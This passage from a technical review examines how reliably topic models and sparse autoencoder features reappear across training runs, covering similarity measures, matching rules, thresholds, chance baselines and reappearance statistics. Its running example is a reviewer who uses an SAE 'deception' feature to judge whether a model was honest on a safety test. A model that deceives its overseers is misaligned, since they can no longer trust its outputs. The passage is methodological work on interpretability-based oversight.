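The same two topics would therefore pass a threshold of 0.7 on Jaccard overlap and cosine, but fail it on rank-biased overlap and Jensen-Shannon similarity. The choice of measure can also affect practical decisions, such as how many topics to use. Magsarjav and colleagues fitted LDA 50 times for each number of topics from 13 to 28 on a collection of newsgroup posts in 20 categories. The runs agreed best at around 20 topics when compared by top words, but at the smallest number tried when compared by Jensen-Shannon similarity. A measure based on top words seems right if people will only read the top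 words, but if later calculations use the full probabilities, the comparison should use them too.

### Similarity between features

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two SAE features by the cosine between their decoder vectors, which they can compute from the weights without running any text through the model. The cosine compares what the features add to the reconstruction, but not whether they activate on the same text.

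Paulo and Belrose therefore also compare encoder vectors, the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determine how strongly each feature responds to an activation. They count a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder comparisons both pair it with the same counterpart, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict figure alongside two looser ones, the average best cosine and the share of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7. Percentages based on different criteria are not directly comparable.

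Two vectors can also have a high cosine just because they share an offset. The vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ are perpendicular, but if we add $(0,0,2)$ to both, their cosine becomes 0.8. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found this effect in real activations. They clustered the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m, and found that the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.362. It fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the overall mean. Some SAE designs build their decoder vectors from such centres, so two runs could look similar simply because nobody removed the mean.

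The alternative is to run both SAEs on the same text and correlate the activations. If $z_t$ and $z'_t$ are the strengths of the two features on token $t$, with averages $\bar z$ and $\bar z'$, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (z_t-\bar z)(z'_t-\bar z')}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z_t-\bar z)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (z'_t-\bar z')^2}}.$$

For topics, an analyst can do the same with each topic's proportions across documents. The correlation depends on the choice of text and is unreliable for a feature that is active on only a dozen tokens. It also ignores the decoder, so two features that are always active together would score 1 even if they added different directions. Picking the highest of thousands of noisy correlations inflates the result. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) avoids this by choosing the partners on one set of inputs and measuring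 the correlation on another.

Matching features by decoder direction and by activation can give noticeably different results. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* measures how many features of a 4,096-feature SAE have a match in each of five larger ones. For Google's Gemini embedding model, 72.6% did by decoder cosine and 59.7% by activation correlation. For a second embedding model, the figures were closer, at 69.4% and 66.4%. The choice of measure may matter less when the aim is only to rank training methods. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched the features of an image model by decoder cosine and then by average activation on 50,000 images, and the methods ranked the same both times.

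### Three matching rules

Suppose runs A and B each have three concepts, with these cosines between them:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Local matching gives each concept in A its best match in B, and here a match needs a cosine above 0.7 to pass. A1 and A2 both match best with B1, at 0.92 and 0.75, so both pass. A3 matches best with B3, but fails at 0.35, so two of the three concepts in A count as shared. If we start from B instead, only B1 has a match above 0.7, and the count drops to one. Anyone who reports a local result should therefore say which run they started from.

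One-to-one matching gives every concept exactly one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Here that is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total of 1.87, while the next best pairing reaches 1.50. Only A1–B1 passes the threshold, so one of the three concepts counts as shared.

Up-to-one matching, the rule in TopicCheck, allows each concept one partner or none. The software first joins the most similar pair, A1–B1. It then skips A2–B1, because B1 already has a partner from run A, and stops because every other cosine is below 0.7. The count is again one, but A2, A3, B2 and B3 stay unpaired. Chuang and colleagues prefer this rule because a forced pair can hide a mismatch. For example, the Supreme Court citation feature that Paulo and Belrose found had a similarity of only 0.10 to its assigned partner.

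A stricter version in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* accepts a pair only if neither concept has another candidate above the threshold. B1 has two candidates above it, so this rule finds no matches. The same nine cosines can give two shared concepts, one or none, depending on the rule.

In large SAEs, however, the rules usually agree. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the features matched under either local or one-to-one matching were matched under both. Paulo and Belrose also found almost no difference. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, SAEs trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their features under ordinary one-to-one matching and 25% to 57% under the stricter version. *Convergent Learning* (2015) found a similar pattern in single units of separately trained neural networks, where the two rules gave most of the highly correlated units the same partner.

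The rules give different results when several concepts in one run are close to a single concept in the other. This can easily happen when one dictionary is much larger than the other and splits a general feature into specific ones. It can also happen in topic models, as with the economic topics in the political blogs. Near-duplicates within a run would have the same effect.

A low threshold makes the rules more likely to disagree. If two vectors each have a cosine of $t$ with a third, their cosine with each other can be as low as $2t^2 - 1$. For $t = 0.9$ that is 0.62, so the two must resemble each other. For $t = 0.7$ it is $-0.02$, so two perpendicular features in run A can both match the diagonal between them in run B. Local matching would then count both as having reappeared, although run B contains only a blend. Counting such collisions is a simple safeguard. *From Repetition to Recognition*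 (2026), a study of disinformation narratives, counts two collisions when three narratives have the same nearest match.

The reviewer with a "deception" feature mainly wants to know whether the second run has a similar feature. Local matching is enough to find out, as long as the reviewer also checks whether the match is closer to some other feature of the first run. One-to-one or up-to-one matching is better for counting how many distinct concepts two runs share.

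The Hungarian algorithm also needs far more computation than local matching. Its number of steps grows with the cube of the number of concepts, so 131,000 features would take about $2 \times 10^{15}$ steps, while local matching needs about $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ comparisons. Magsarjav and colleagues used a faster one-to-one method that takes good pairs as it finds them. In their early tests it made little difference.

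The Hungarian algorithm can also lose a valid match, because the total it maximizes includes pairs that will later fail the threshold. Suppose A1 has cosines of 0.72 and 0.65 with B1 and B2, and A2 has 0.69 and 0.40. The algorithm chooses A1–B2 and A2–B1, which have the highest total, 1.34. Both pairs fail a threshold of 0.7, and the valid match A1–B1 is lost. Discarding pairs below the threshold before matching avoids this.

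With more than two runs, the software also needs a rule for when a concept belongs to a group. TopicCheck can merge two groups if their most similar members pass the threshold. For example, suppose three runs each have one concept, pointing at 0, 40 and 80 degrees in a plane. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.77, so at a threshold of 0.7 all three end up in one group, even though the first and last have a cosine of only 0.17. Requiring every pair in a group to pass would prevent such chains.

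### Choosing a threshold

Most of these SAE studies use a cosine cut-off of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines of their matched pairs formed a high cluster and a low cluster, so a cut-off between them makes sense. But a pair that only just passes is not very close. At a cosine of 0.7, the two vectors are about 46 degrees apart, and only 49% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

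The percentage of features that count as stable therefore depends on the cut-off. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cut-off, the percentage fell for every type of SAE they tested, but the ranking of the types did not change. This suggests that comparing two SAEs at the same cut-off is safer than relying on either percentage alone.

Averaging the similarities avoids choosing a threshold but hides how much they vary. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) proposes the mean similarity over matched pairs as a standard score and reports 0.80 for TopK SAEs. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, or that 80% of the pairs have a similarity of 1 and the rest have a similarity of 0. At a threshold of 0.9, none of the features would match in the first case and 80% would in the second. A histogram of the similarities would distinguish the two cases.

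A fixed threshold may also suit some SAEs better than others. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found very few matches in SAEs with 256 active features and suspected that 0.7 was too strict for them. They set a new threshold that only 5% of comparisons between randomly paired features exceeded. This raised the share of matches from 1.0–4.4% to 12.6–15%. SAEs with 64 or 128 active features still had 65.7–83.5%, so the threshold explained only a small part of the gap.

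Chuang and colleagues let the user choose the threshold. They follow guidelines for human coders of texts, in which the acceptable level of agreement depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. By that standard, a feature that could determine whether a model passes a safety test needs a closer match than one in an exploratory survey.

### What chance would produce

Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.04 for the 512-dimensional activations that Lim and colleagues used. Even the closest of 8,192 random directions would usually have a cosine below 0.2 with a given direction. In three dimensions, a random direction has a 15% chance of having a cosine of at least 0.7 with a given direction, and the chance that at least one of 20 does is 96%.

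A formula for random vectors may set the chance level too low, because the vectors in a real dictionary are not spread evenly. Lim and colleagues instead applied a random rotation to the partner dictionary. This preserves the angles between its vectors, including those in any dense clusters, but destroys its correspondence with the other run. No pair reached 0.7 after the rotation.

Another option is a random dictionary of the same size. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on image models with the decoder vectors frozen at their random starting values, so only the encoder could learn. Li then tested whether removing a feature from the model had nearly the same effect as removing its match. No match from a random dictionary passed, and neither did any pair after Li shuffled the matches between trained SAEs.

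Chance matters more for lists of words. Two random ten-word lists share 0.1 words on average if drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but five if drawn from a vocabulary of 20. Topics from the same collection also tend to share its most common words. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), which concerns a different kind of explanation, points out that a Jaccard distance of 0.4 is hard to interpret without a random reference, because it could reflect real disagreement or only random variation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that many similarity measures are above zero by chance, by an amount that depends on the measure and the preprocessing. It recommends estimating this chance level by shuffling the data and repeating the whole calculation.

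Two runs can also match for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* tests whether similar training data alone could explain the matches by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the same pairs of datasets. The median share of matching directions was 1%, compared with 26% to 59% for the SAEs.

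### Whether matched features fire on the same text

A rotation test cannot rule out every false match. If both runs place many features in the same small region, a feature may score above 0.7 with a neighbour of its true counterpart. The test would not reveal this false match, because rotating one dictionary moves the whole region away. Lim and colleagues therefore took the features of Pythia-70m that had a match in every other run and correlated their activations with those of their matches on 1.31 million tokens.

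The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match, but at most 0.03 for the second-best match, the nearest neighbour within the same SAE, and a random feature that was active equally often. In the most crowded regions, where a false match seemed most likely, the correlation rose to 0.95. For these SAEs at least, decoder cosine appears to find the right counterpart and not just a nearby direction. However, all the runs saw the data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes seeds easier to match.

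This check takes little work for a single feature, since the reviewer only needs to run both SAEs on the same text. That text should include the safety test itself, because two "deception" features could match on ordinary web pages but differ on the answer under review.

Two features with matched activations may still have different effects on the model. Li measured the effect directly by removing a feature and its match in turn and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Li paired features one-to-one without requiring a minimum cosine, and between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. Li also made copies of the SAEs in which every feature kept its decoder vector but received another feature's encoder. No pair passed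 in this test, although each had a decoder cosine of exactly 1.

A cheaper comparison at the layer itself predicted the outcome for all but 1.3% of the pairs or fewer on the first set of test images. It combines the decoder cosine $c$, the cosine $\rho$ between the two features' activations, and the ratio $r$ of their overall strengths:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. Even with the most favourable $r$, the error is $1-(c\rho)^2$, so $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore fails however well the activations agree. With $\rho = 0.90$, the decoder cosine must be at least 0.96. Li studied only image models, and other cut-offs may suit language models. But a match at 0.7 seems too loose for the reviewer to assume that intervening on one run's "deception" feature would work the same way on its counterpart.

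## Measuring how often a concept reappears

The reviewer can estimate the "deception" feature's reappearance rate by retraining the SAE several times on the same data, with the same settings and a new seed each time. This rate is the chance that another such run contains a match for the feature. A single retraining shows only whether one other run contains a match.

Gerasimov and colleagues estimate this rate by training $N+1$ SAEs and choosing one of them as the anchor. For each feature $i$ of the anchor, they count how many of the other $N$ runs contain a match. If that count is $X_i$, the estimate is

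$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{N}.$$

The count excludes the anchor run, because every feature would match itself. If the seeds are independent, $X_i$ has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a biased coin.

The rate depends on the matching rule, since a stricter cut-off can only lower it. It also reflects only what varied between runs. All 96 SAEs in this study saw the data in the same order, so the rates don't reflect the effect of data order.

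### What a few runs can establish

Suppose the reviewer trains five more SAEs and four of them contain a match. The estimate is 0.8. The usual textbook interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 0.45 to 1.15, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval, which Gerasimov and colleagues describe as typically better calibrated near 0 and 1, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

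If a feature has a match in four out of five runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its reappearance rate is about 0.38 to 0.96. This range is too wide to tell whether nearly every run would find the feature or most would miss it.

Even a perfect record proves less than one might expect. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $N$ matches in $N$ runs is $p^N$. The reviewer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5%. This leaves the following lower limits:

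| Matches | Rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.69 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

To show a rate of at least 0.95, the reviewer needs 59 matches in 59 runs. If one run has no match, the reviewer needs 92 matches in 93 runs.

Few people will retrain a large SAE 59 times to check one feature, but two more runs are enough to catch the least repeatable features. A feature with a rate of 0.05 or less would match in both runs at most once in 400 times, and a feature with a rate of 0.95 or more would be missing from both just as rarely. But a feature with a rate of 0.6 would match in both 36% of the time, so two matches cannot show that a feature is highly repeatable.

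Comparing every pair of runs does not solve this problem. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but a single odd run affects nine of them, so the 45 results are not independent.

A run can also miss many concepts even when the ones it finds have a high average rate of reappearance. For example, if 50 of 100 possible concepts each appear in 90% of runs and the other 50 each appear in 10%, a typical run contains 45 of the common concepts and 5 of the rare ones. The average rate for those 50 concepts is 82%. An analyst who saw only that average might think the run had found nearly every concept, although it had missed half of them.

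### Repeatability of topic models

Most studies of topic models report the average similarity between runs rather than how often each topic reappears. One exception is a study by Chuang and colleagues, which ran a topic model 50 times on political blogs. The Obama topic appeared in every run, so it had a match in all 49 other runs, which puts its rate of reappearance at 0.94 or higher.

Belford and colleagues tested a wider range of texts, running LDA 100 times on each of ten collections, which included news articles, Wikipedia pages and tweets. They set the number of topics, from 4 to 20, to match the number of categories people had assigned to the texts. For every pair of runs, they matched the topics one-to-one and averaged the Jaccard overlap of the top ten words. The result ranged from 0.53 for New York Times articles from 2003 to 0.86 for BBC news. An overlap of 0.53 means that two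 lists share about seven of their ten words, and 0.86 means a little over nine.

They also tested non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of words and documents by multiplying two smaller tables. With random starting values, it scored between 0.64 and 0.88 and did better than LDA on eight of the ten collections. The number of topics does not explain the differences between collections. LDA scored 0.65 with four topics on New York Times articles from 1999, but 0.79 with ten topics on a set of Wikipedia pages.

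A topic's top documents can change more between runs than its top words do. In one LDA run on the 2003 articles, the top words of the sport topic were game, team, season, play, coach, games, points, players, against and football. Another run shared seven of these words but also had "giants" and "jets", the names of New York's football teams. Both topics are recognizably about sport, but only one article was among the ten most strongly associated with each. Many sports articles probably had nearly equal proportions of the topic, so small changes could reorder them. Still, a researcher who read the top articles to understand the topic would have read almost entirely different ones in each run.

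Belford and colleagues then assigned every article to its largest topic and compared the groupings using normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The 100 LDA runs on the 2003 articles form 4,950 pairs. No two runs gave the same grouping, only 0.3% of pairs scored 0.9 or more, and the average score was 0.66.

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, compared the repeatability of four newer topic models, which use neural networks, with that of LDA as implemented in Mallet, a widely used program. They ran each model ten times in each of 16 conditions, which combined two datasets (14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills in the US Congress), two vocabulary sizes and four numbers of topics (25, 50, 100 and 200). They measured the distance between matched topics using rank-biased overlap, so a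 distance of 0 means identical word lists.

In the main experiment, each run used different, randomly chosen settings. LDA had the smallest distances in all 16 conditions, between 0.22 and 0.41, while the neural models ranged from 0.38 to 0.84. Varying the settings suits an analyst who does not know which ones to use, but it mixes the effect of the settings with that of the seed.

When only the seed changed, the gap was much smaller. LDA was still the most repeatable in 10 of the 16 conditions, but with 200 topics and the larger vocabulary, one neural model's distance on the bills fell from 0.70 to 0.29, below LDA's 0.37. Another neural model had distances of 0.24 to 0.33 on Wikipedia but up to 0.81 on the bills. Part of that difference may come from the settings, because Hoyle and colleagues ran each collection with the settings that had worked best on the other. Either way, an analyst can't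 assume that a method that was repeatable on one collection will be repeatable on the next. None of 35 papers that proposed new neural topic models compared models on stability.

Adding topics can make a model look more or less stable, depending on what one compares. Between runs that differed only in their seed, the distance between LDA's topics on the bills rose from 0.26 with 25 topics to 0.36 with 200, using the smaller vocabulary. But the rankings of documents within each topic became slightly more similar, with their distance falling from 0.76 to 0.70, and on Wikipedia that distance fell from 0.70 to 0.54.

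Stine and Deitrick (2025), in *The Differential Meaning of Models*, tested whether two runs arrange the documents in the same way, without comparing the topics themselves. They fitted LDA to 24,378 album reviews, using ten seeds for each of nine topic counts from 5 to 1,000. For each run, they calculated how much the topic proportions differed between every pair of reviews in a sample of 1,000. They then compared the runs' tables of pairwise differences, using a distance that is 0 when two tables have the same shape.

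The seed mattered most with 5 topics, where the average distance between runs was 0.333, and least with 200, where it was 0.249. With 500 or more topics, it was above 0.31 again. However, the distance between an LDA run and a random arrangement fell from 0.996 with 5 topics to 0.923 with 1,000. Dividing the average distance between runs by this random distance gives 0.340 for 1,000 topics, slightly worse than the 0.334 for 5, while 200 topics still has the lowest value, 0.254. So the evidence that a moderate number of topics works best for these reviews is stronger than the evidence that very few topics are the worst choice.

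### Repeatability of SAE features

The 30% that Paulo and Belrose report for Llama 3 8B comes from one pair of seeds. With the same strict matching rule, 42% of features matched between two SAEs of about 33,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

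This result shows that some features reappear far more often than others. If every feature had a 42% chance of matching in each run, the share with no match in eight runs would be $0.58^8$, or about 1%. Many features must therefore have match rates close to zero.

Longer training raises the overlap, but Paulo and Belrose found that a larger dictionary lowers it. The overlap was also lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle of the model. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of features matched, but they used smaller dictionaries and penalised SAEs, which are more repeatable.

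With 96 runs, Gerasimov and colleagues could estimate a rate for each feature. The average rate in their main experiment, on GPT-2 with a dictionary of 16,384 features, was about 0.75. They call a feature stable if its estimated rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They found that 52.2% of the features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The remaining 38% fell in between, and their rates must average roughly 0.6 to be consistent with the overall average. Even with this many runs, the classification of features near the cutoffs is uncertain. For example, a feature with 91 matches in 95 just qualifies as stable, but its Wilson interval is 0.90 to 0.98.

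These shares vary a lot between models and layers. In layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, 0.5% of the features were unstable, compared with 21.9% in layer 4 of GPT-2. The effect of dictionary size was less consistent than Paulo and Belrose found. When the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 65,000 features, the unstable share rose from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 21.9% to 8.8% in layer 4 of GPT-2. The matching rule may contribute to this, because Gerasimov and colleagues accept any sufficiently similar feature in the other run as a match, and a larger dictionary offers more candidates.

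### What the unstable features are like

If the unstable features contributed little to the model's behaviour, a reviewer could worry less about them. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by switching off random sets of features and measuring the damage. Unstable features are active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, versus 0.44% for stable ones), so the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. They repeated each draw ten times.

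Removing the unstable features barely worsened the reconstruction, while removing far fewer stable features worsened it substantially. When the damaged reconstructions were fed back into GPT-2, losing the stable features also harmed next-token prediction much more than losing the unstable ones.

This is reassuring about unstable features as a group, but less so about a particular one, because the test averages over ordinary text and randomly chosen features. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 could have almost no effect on that average and still matter for the answer under review.

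Stable and unstable features also have different labels. Among features whose labels scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature had the label "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", and a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given 100 labels sorted into the two groups, GPT-5 sorted another 100 with 88% accuracy.

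A reviewer can use a label's wording as a rough guide to whether a feature is stable. This comparison covered 1,020 unstable and 6,547 stable features. The percentages imply that about 35% of the features with "substring" in their label were unstable, compared with about 2% of those with "phrase". A label such as "deception" is mild evidence of stability because it does not describe spelling. But these figures leave out the features with intermediate rates, and they come from a single SAE on GPT-2.

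Individual unstable features rarely reappear in another run, but the unstable features of different runs occupy a similar space. Gerasimov and colleagues computed the main directions along which one run's unstable features vary. These directions accounted for nearly as much of the variation in another run's unstable features as that run's own main directions did. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites related work in which SAE features span similar spaces even in different language models.

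A shared space is much less useful to a reviewer than a shared feature, though. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and the unstable features filled the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of them, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable features. That is still far too many to interpret as one concept. If the "deception" feature disappears on retraining, knowing that its direction lies in a reproducible 450-dimensional space does not help a reviewer decide whether the model was honest.

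### Reconstruction settles first

People who train SAEs usually watch the reconstruction error and may stop when it levels off. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* shows that this can be far too early for separate runs to learn similar features. In SAEs trained on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, the reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At that stage, the decoder vectors of different runs were no more similar than those of random dictionaries. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached an average best cosine of 0.73, 2.44 times the random level.

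Longer training may also reduce the effect of dictionary size. In one layer of Pythia-410M, Liu tried dictionaries of very different sizes relative to the number of dimensions that the activations effectively use. With enough training, they all reached between 4.3 and 4.7 times the random level. Larger dictionaries could therefore overlap less partly because they have not been trained enough. These multiples do not measure the share of features that match, so they do not contradict the lower overlap that Paulo and Belrose found.

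Checking too early can also give a falsely good result. Some training methods restart features that have stopped activating. In Liu's experiment, restarting features raised the similarity between runs to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the similarity then fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts.

More training reduces instability but does not eliminate it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

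### Predicting repeatability from one run

Retraining is expensive, so it would be useful to predict from a single run which features will reappear. Paulo and Belrose found no simple relationship between how often a feature is active and whether it reappears. The features active least often tended to have no counterpart in any other run, but many other features without a counterpart were active more often than those that appeared in every run.

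Lim and colleagues combined six statistics, all of which come from one SAE and a sample of 1.31 million tokens:

- how often the feature is active
- how strong it is on average when active
- how much the reconstruction error grows without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder offset, which affects how easily it becomes active
- its crowding, meaning the average cosine between its decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary

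They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had none. They then fitted a logistic regression to combine the six statistics into a score, and measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. Activation frequency alone gave 0.610, and all six statistics together gave 0.869.

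Crowding alone reached 0.816, with features in crowded regions reappearing more often. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave more freedom. Perhaps crowded regions contain important concepts to which every run devotes many features. Chance matches with neighbours are an unlikely explanation, because the activations of matched features agreed closely.

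An AUROC of 0.869 still means that about one in eight pairs is in the wrong order. The test was also easier than the reviewer's task, because Lim and colleagues left out features that matched in only one of the two other runs and those that were active fewer than 100 times. The "deception" feature could belong to either excluded group. The stable features were a mixed set, since matching in both other runs is compatible with a reappearance rate as low as 0.22. However, the prediction improved slightly with five runs instead of three.

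The prediction was weaker when more features were active at once, with an AUROC of 0.708 at $k = 256$. With $k = 64$, 64.2% of all features were stable, but with $k = 256$ only 3.4% were. More than two-thirds of the features at $k = 256$ never became active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. The activations have just 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active features is hardly sparse.

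A predictor is most useful if it also works on models for which nobody has trained several SAEs. The predictor fitted to Pythia-70m worked almost as well on Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m as predictors fitted to those models did. But on GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing.

The cause was a difference in scale. Before combining the six statistics, the software subtracts each one's average and divides by its standard deviation to make them comparable. Lim and colleagues had used the averages and standard deviations from Pythia-70m. But the effect on reconstruction error varies 142 times as much in GPT-2, so it outweighed the other five statistics. When they recalculated the averages and standard deviations on GPT-2, the AUROC rose to 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a predictor fitted to GPT-2 itself.

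The repair needs no extra SAEs, but someone unaware of the problem would have had no warning, because the predictor would still have scored every feature and tended to give the unstable ones higher scores. Predictors also performed poorly on SAEs with a different amount of training. One fitted to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on SAEs trained on a billion. For now, such a predictor seems good for deciding which features to check first, but a reviewer relying on a feature should still retrain the SAE.

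### Why percentages from different studies are not comparable

It is tempting to line up the headline figures and conclude that SAEs are more repeatable on one model than on another:

| Study | Model and dictionary | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Features whose encoder and decoder both match in one other run | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Features whose decoder matches in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
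| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 8,192 features | Features whose decoder matches in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Liu | Small arithmetic model | Average best cosine between decoder vectors | 0.73 |

The number of runs alone can change the percentage. Suppose half the features in a dictionary reappear every time and the other half reappear in 50% of runs. On average, 75% of the features will match in one other run, and 62.5% will match in both of two other runs. If a feature has to match in at least 95% of 95 runs, only 50% qualify.

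The choice of similarity measure has a comparable effect. *Beyond SAEs* used several measures to compare the same penalised SAEs, which were trained on an image model with three seeds. The average similarity was 0.525 for decoder vectors, 0.595 for the features' activation patterns across 50,000 images, and 0.417 for the correlation between activations.

Studies also differ in which features they count. Lim and colleagues report 3.4% or about 16% for the same SAEs at $k = 256$, depending on whether they include features that are never or rarely active. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts a feature as live only if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

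Even comparisons within one study can mislead if the dictionaries contain different numbers of dead features, or if one SAE was trained long enough for its features to settle and the other was not.

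## Testing whether repeatable concepts are correct

Even if the reviewer retrains the SAE many times and nearly every run contains a match for the "deception" feature, the feature may not correspond to anything real in the model. A scale that reads two kilograms too high gives the same wrong weight every time. Similarly, retraining can only reveal errors that vary between runs, and an error that comes from the method, the settings or the data may recur in every run.

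The sparsity requirement can cause such an error because it rewards absorption in every run. Allowing too few active features can also produce the same wrong mixtures of concepts in every run.

Runs may also agree because they started in the same place. Archetypal SAEs, which build their decoder vectors from the centres of clusters of activations, had seemed unusually repeatable. Brzozowski and Chung point out that the decoders of two such runs are identical before training. When they gave ordinary TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m the same starting point, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between matched features fell from 0.200 to 0.112, below the 0.170 of the archetypal SAEs.

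Brzozowski and Chung therefore recommend tracking the distance between runs throughout training. If two runs start far apart and grow closer, the data must be pulling them towards similar features. If they were close throughout, their agreement is no evidence of this. Runs that converge could still be making the same mistake, so the reviewer also needs a test with a known answer.

### Repeatable topics that differ from the true ones

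Nobody knows the true topics of a newspaper archive, so Magsarjav and colleagues used artificial documents. They defined ten topics over a vocabulary of 1,000 words and generated 50 collections from those topics, following the process LDA assumes. Each collection had 1,000 documents of 100 to 300 words. They then fitted LDA to each collection 50 times with different seeds.

They repeated the experiment with five kinds of topics. In the simplest kind, each topic has 100 words of its own, all equally probable. Two kinds come from Dirichlet distributions, as LDA assumes. In the last two, each topic's word probabilities form a bell curve centered on a different part of the vocabulary, narrow in one kind and wide in the other.

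To summarise the results, they define a measure called Instability. Let $m_i$ be the set of similarity scores for collection $i$, with mean $\bar m_i$. Over $t$ collections,

$$\text{Instability} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sqrt{(\bar m_i - 1)^2 + \text{var}(m_i)^2}.$$

The best possible value is 0. For repeatability, the scores compare the first fit of a collection with its other 49 fits. For recovery, they compare all 50 fits with the true topics.

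Suppose four later fits of a collection have similarities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85 to the first. The mean is 0.90, the variance is 0.00125, and the Instability is 0.10. If the same four fits have similarities of 0.70, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50 to the true topics, the Instability measured against those topics is 0.40. The fits would then agree with each other much better than with the true topics.

The variance has little effect on Instability. If half the fits scored 1 and the other half 0.5, Instability would be 0.258, barely worse than the 0.25 for fits that all scored 0.75. Reporting the variance separately is therefore worthwhile.

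LDA was generally more repeatable than accurate. When Magsarjav and colleagues compared all the word probabilities using Jensen-Shannon similarity, the fits were much closer to each other than to the true topics for all five kinds. Comparing only the top ten words usually gave the same result, but the gap was smaller for the narrow bell curves and disappeared for the fully separated topics, where the fits matched the true top words at least as well as they matched each other.

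Even a good method should show some gap. All 50 fits of a collection use the same documents, so any chance patterns in the words of those documents affect every fit. SAE runs trained on the same text have the same problem, and training on different samples of text would expose this part of the error.

The exception for separated topics is harder to interpret because each of those topics has 100 equally probable words. Its "top ten" therefore depends on how the software breaks ties, which the paper does not explain. The result may be weaker evidence about LDA's ability to find the right words than it seems.

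Analysts often judge topics by coherence instead, which measures how much more often a topic's top words occur near each other than they would by chance. Coherence peaked at the correct number of topics, ten, when the topics were fully separated. For the other kinds, it generally peaked below ten, probably because merging two related topics can still produce a list of words that belong together. Instability usually reached a minimum or levelled off near ten, although this pattern was weak for the wide bell curves. Repeatability can therefore help an analyst choose the number of topics, but it does not show that the topics are correct.

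Magsarjav and colleagues also calculated coherence for their newsgroup posts. The runs agreed best on the top words at 20 topics, but coherence kept rising beyond that number before levelling off. This experiment could not measure recovery because nobody knows the posts' true topics. The 20 newsgroup categories are not a substitute, since one newsgroup may discuss several topics and several newsgroups may share one.

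### Known features that SAEs do not recover

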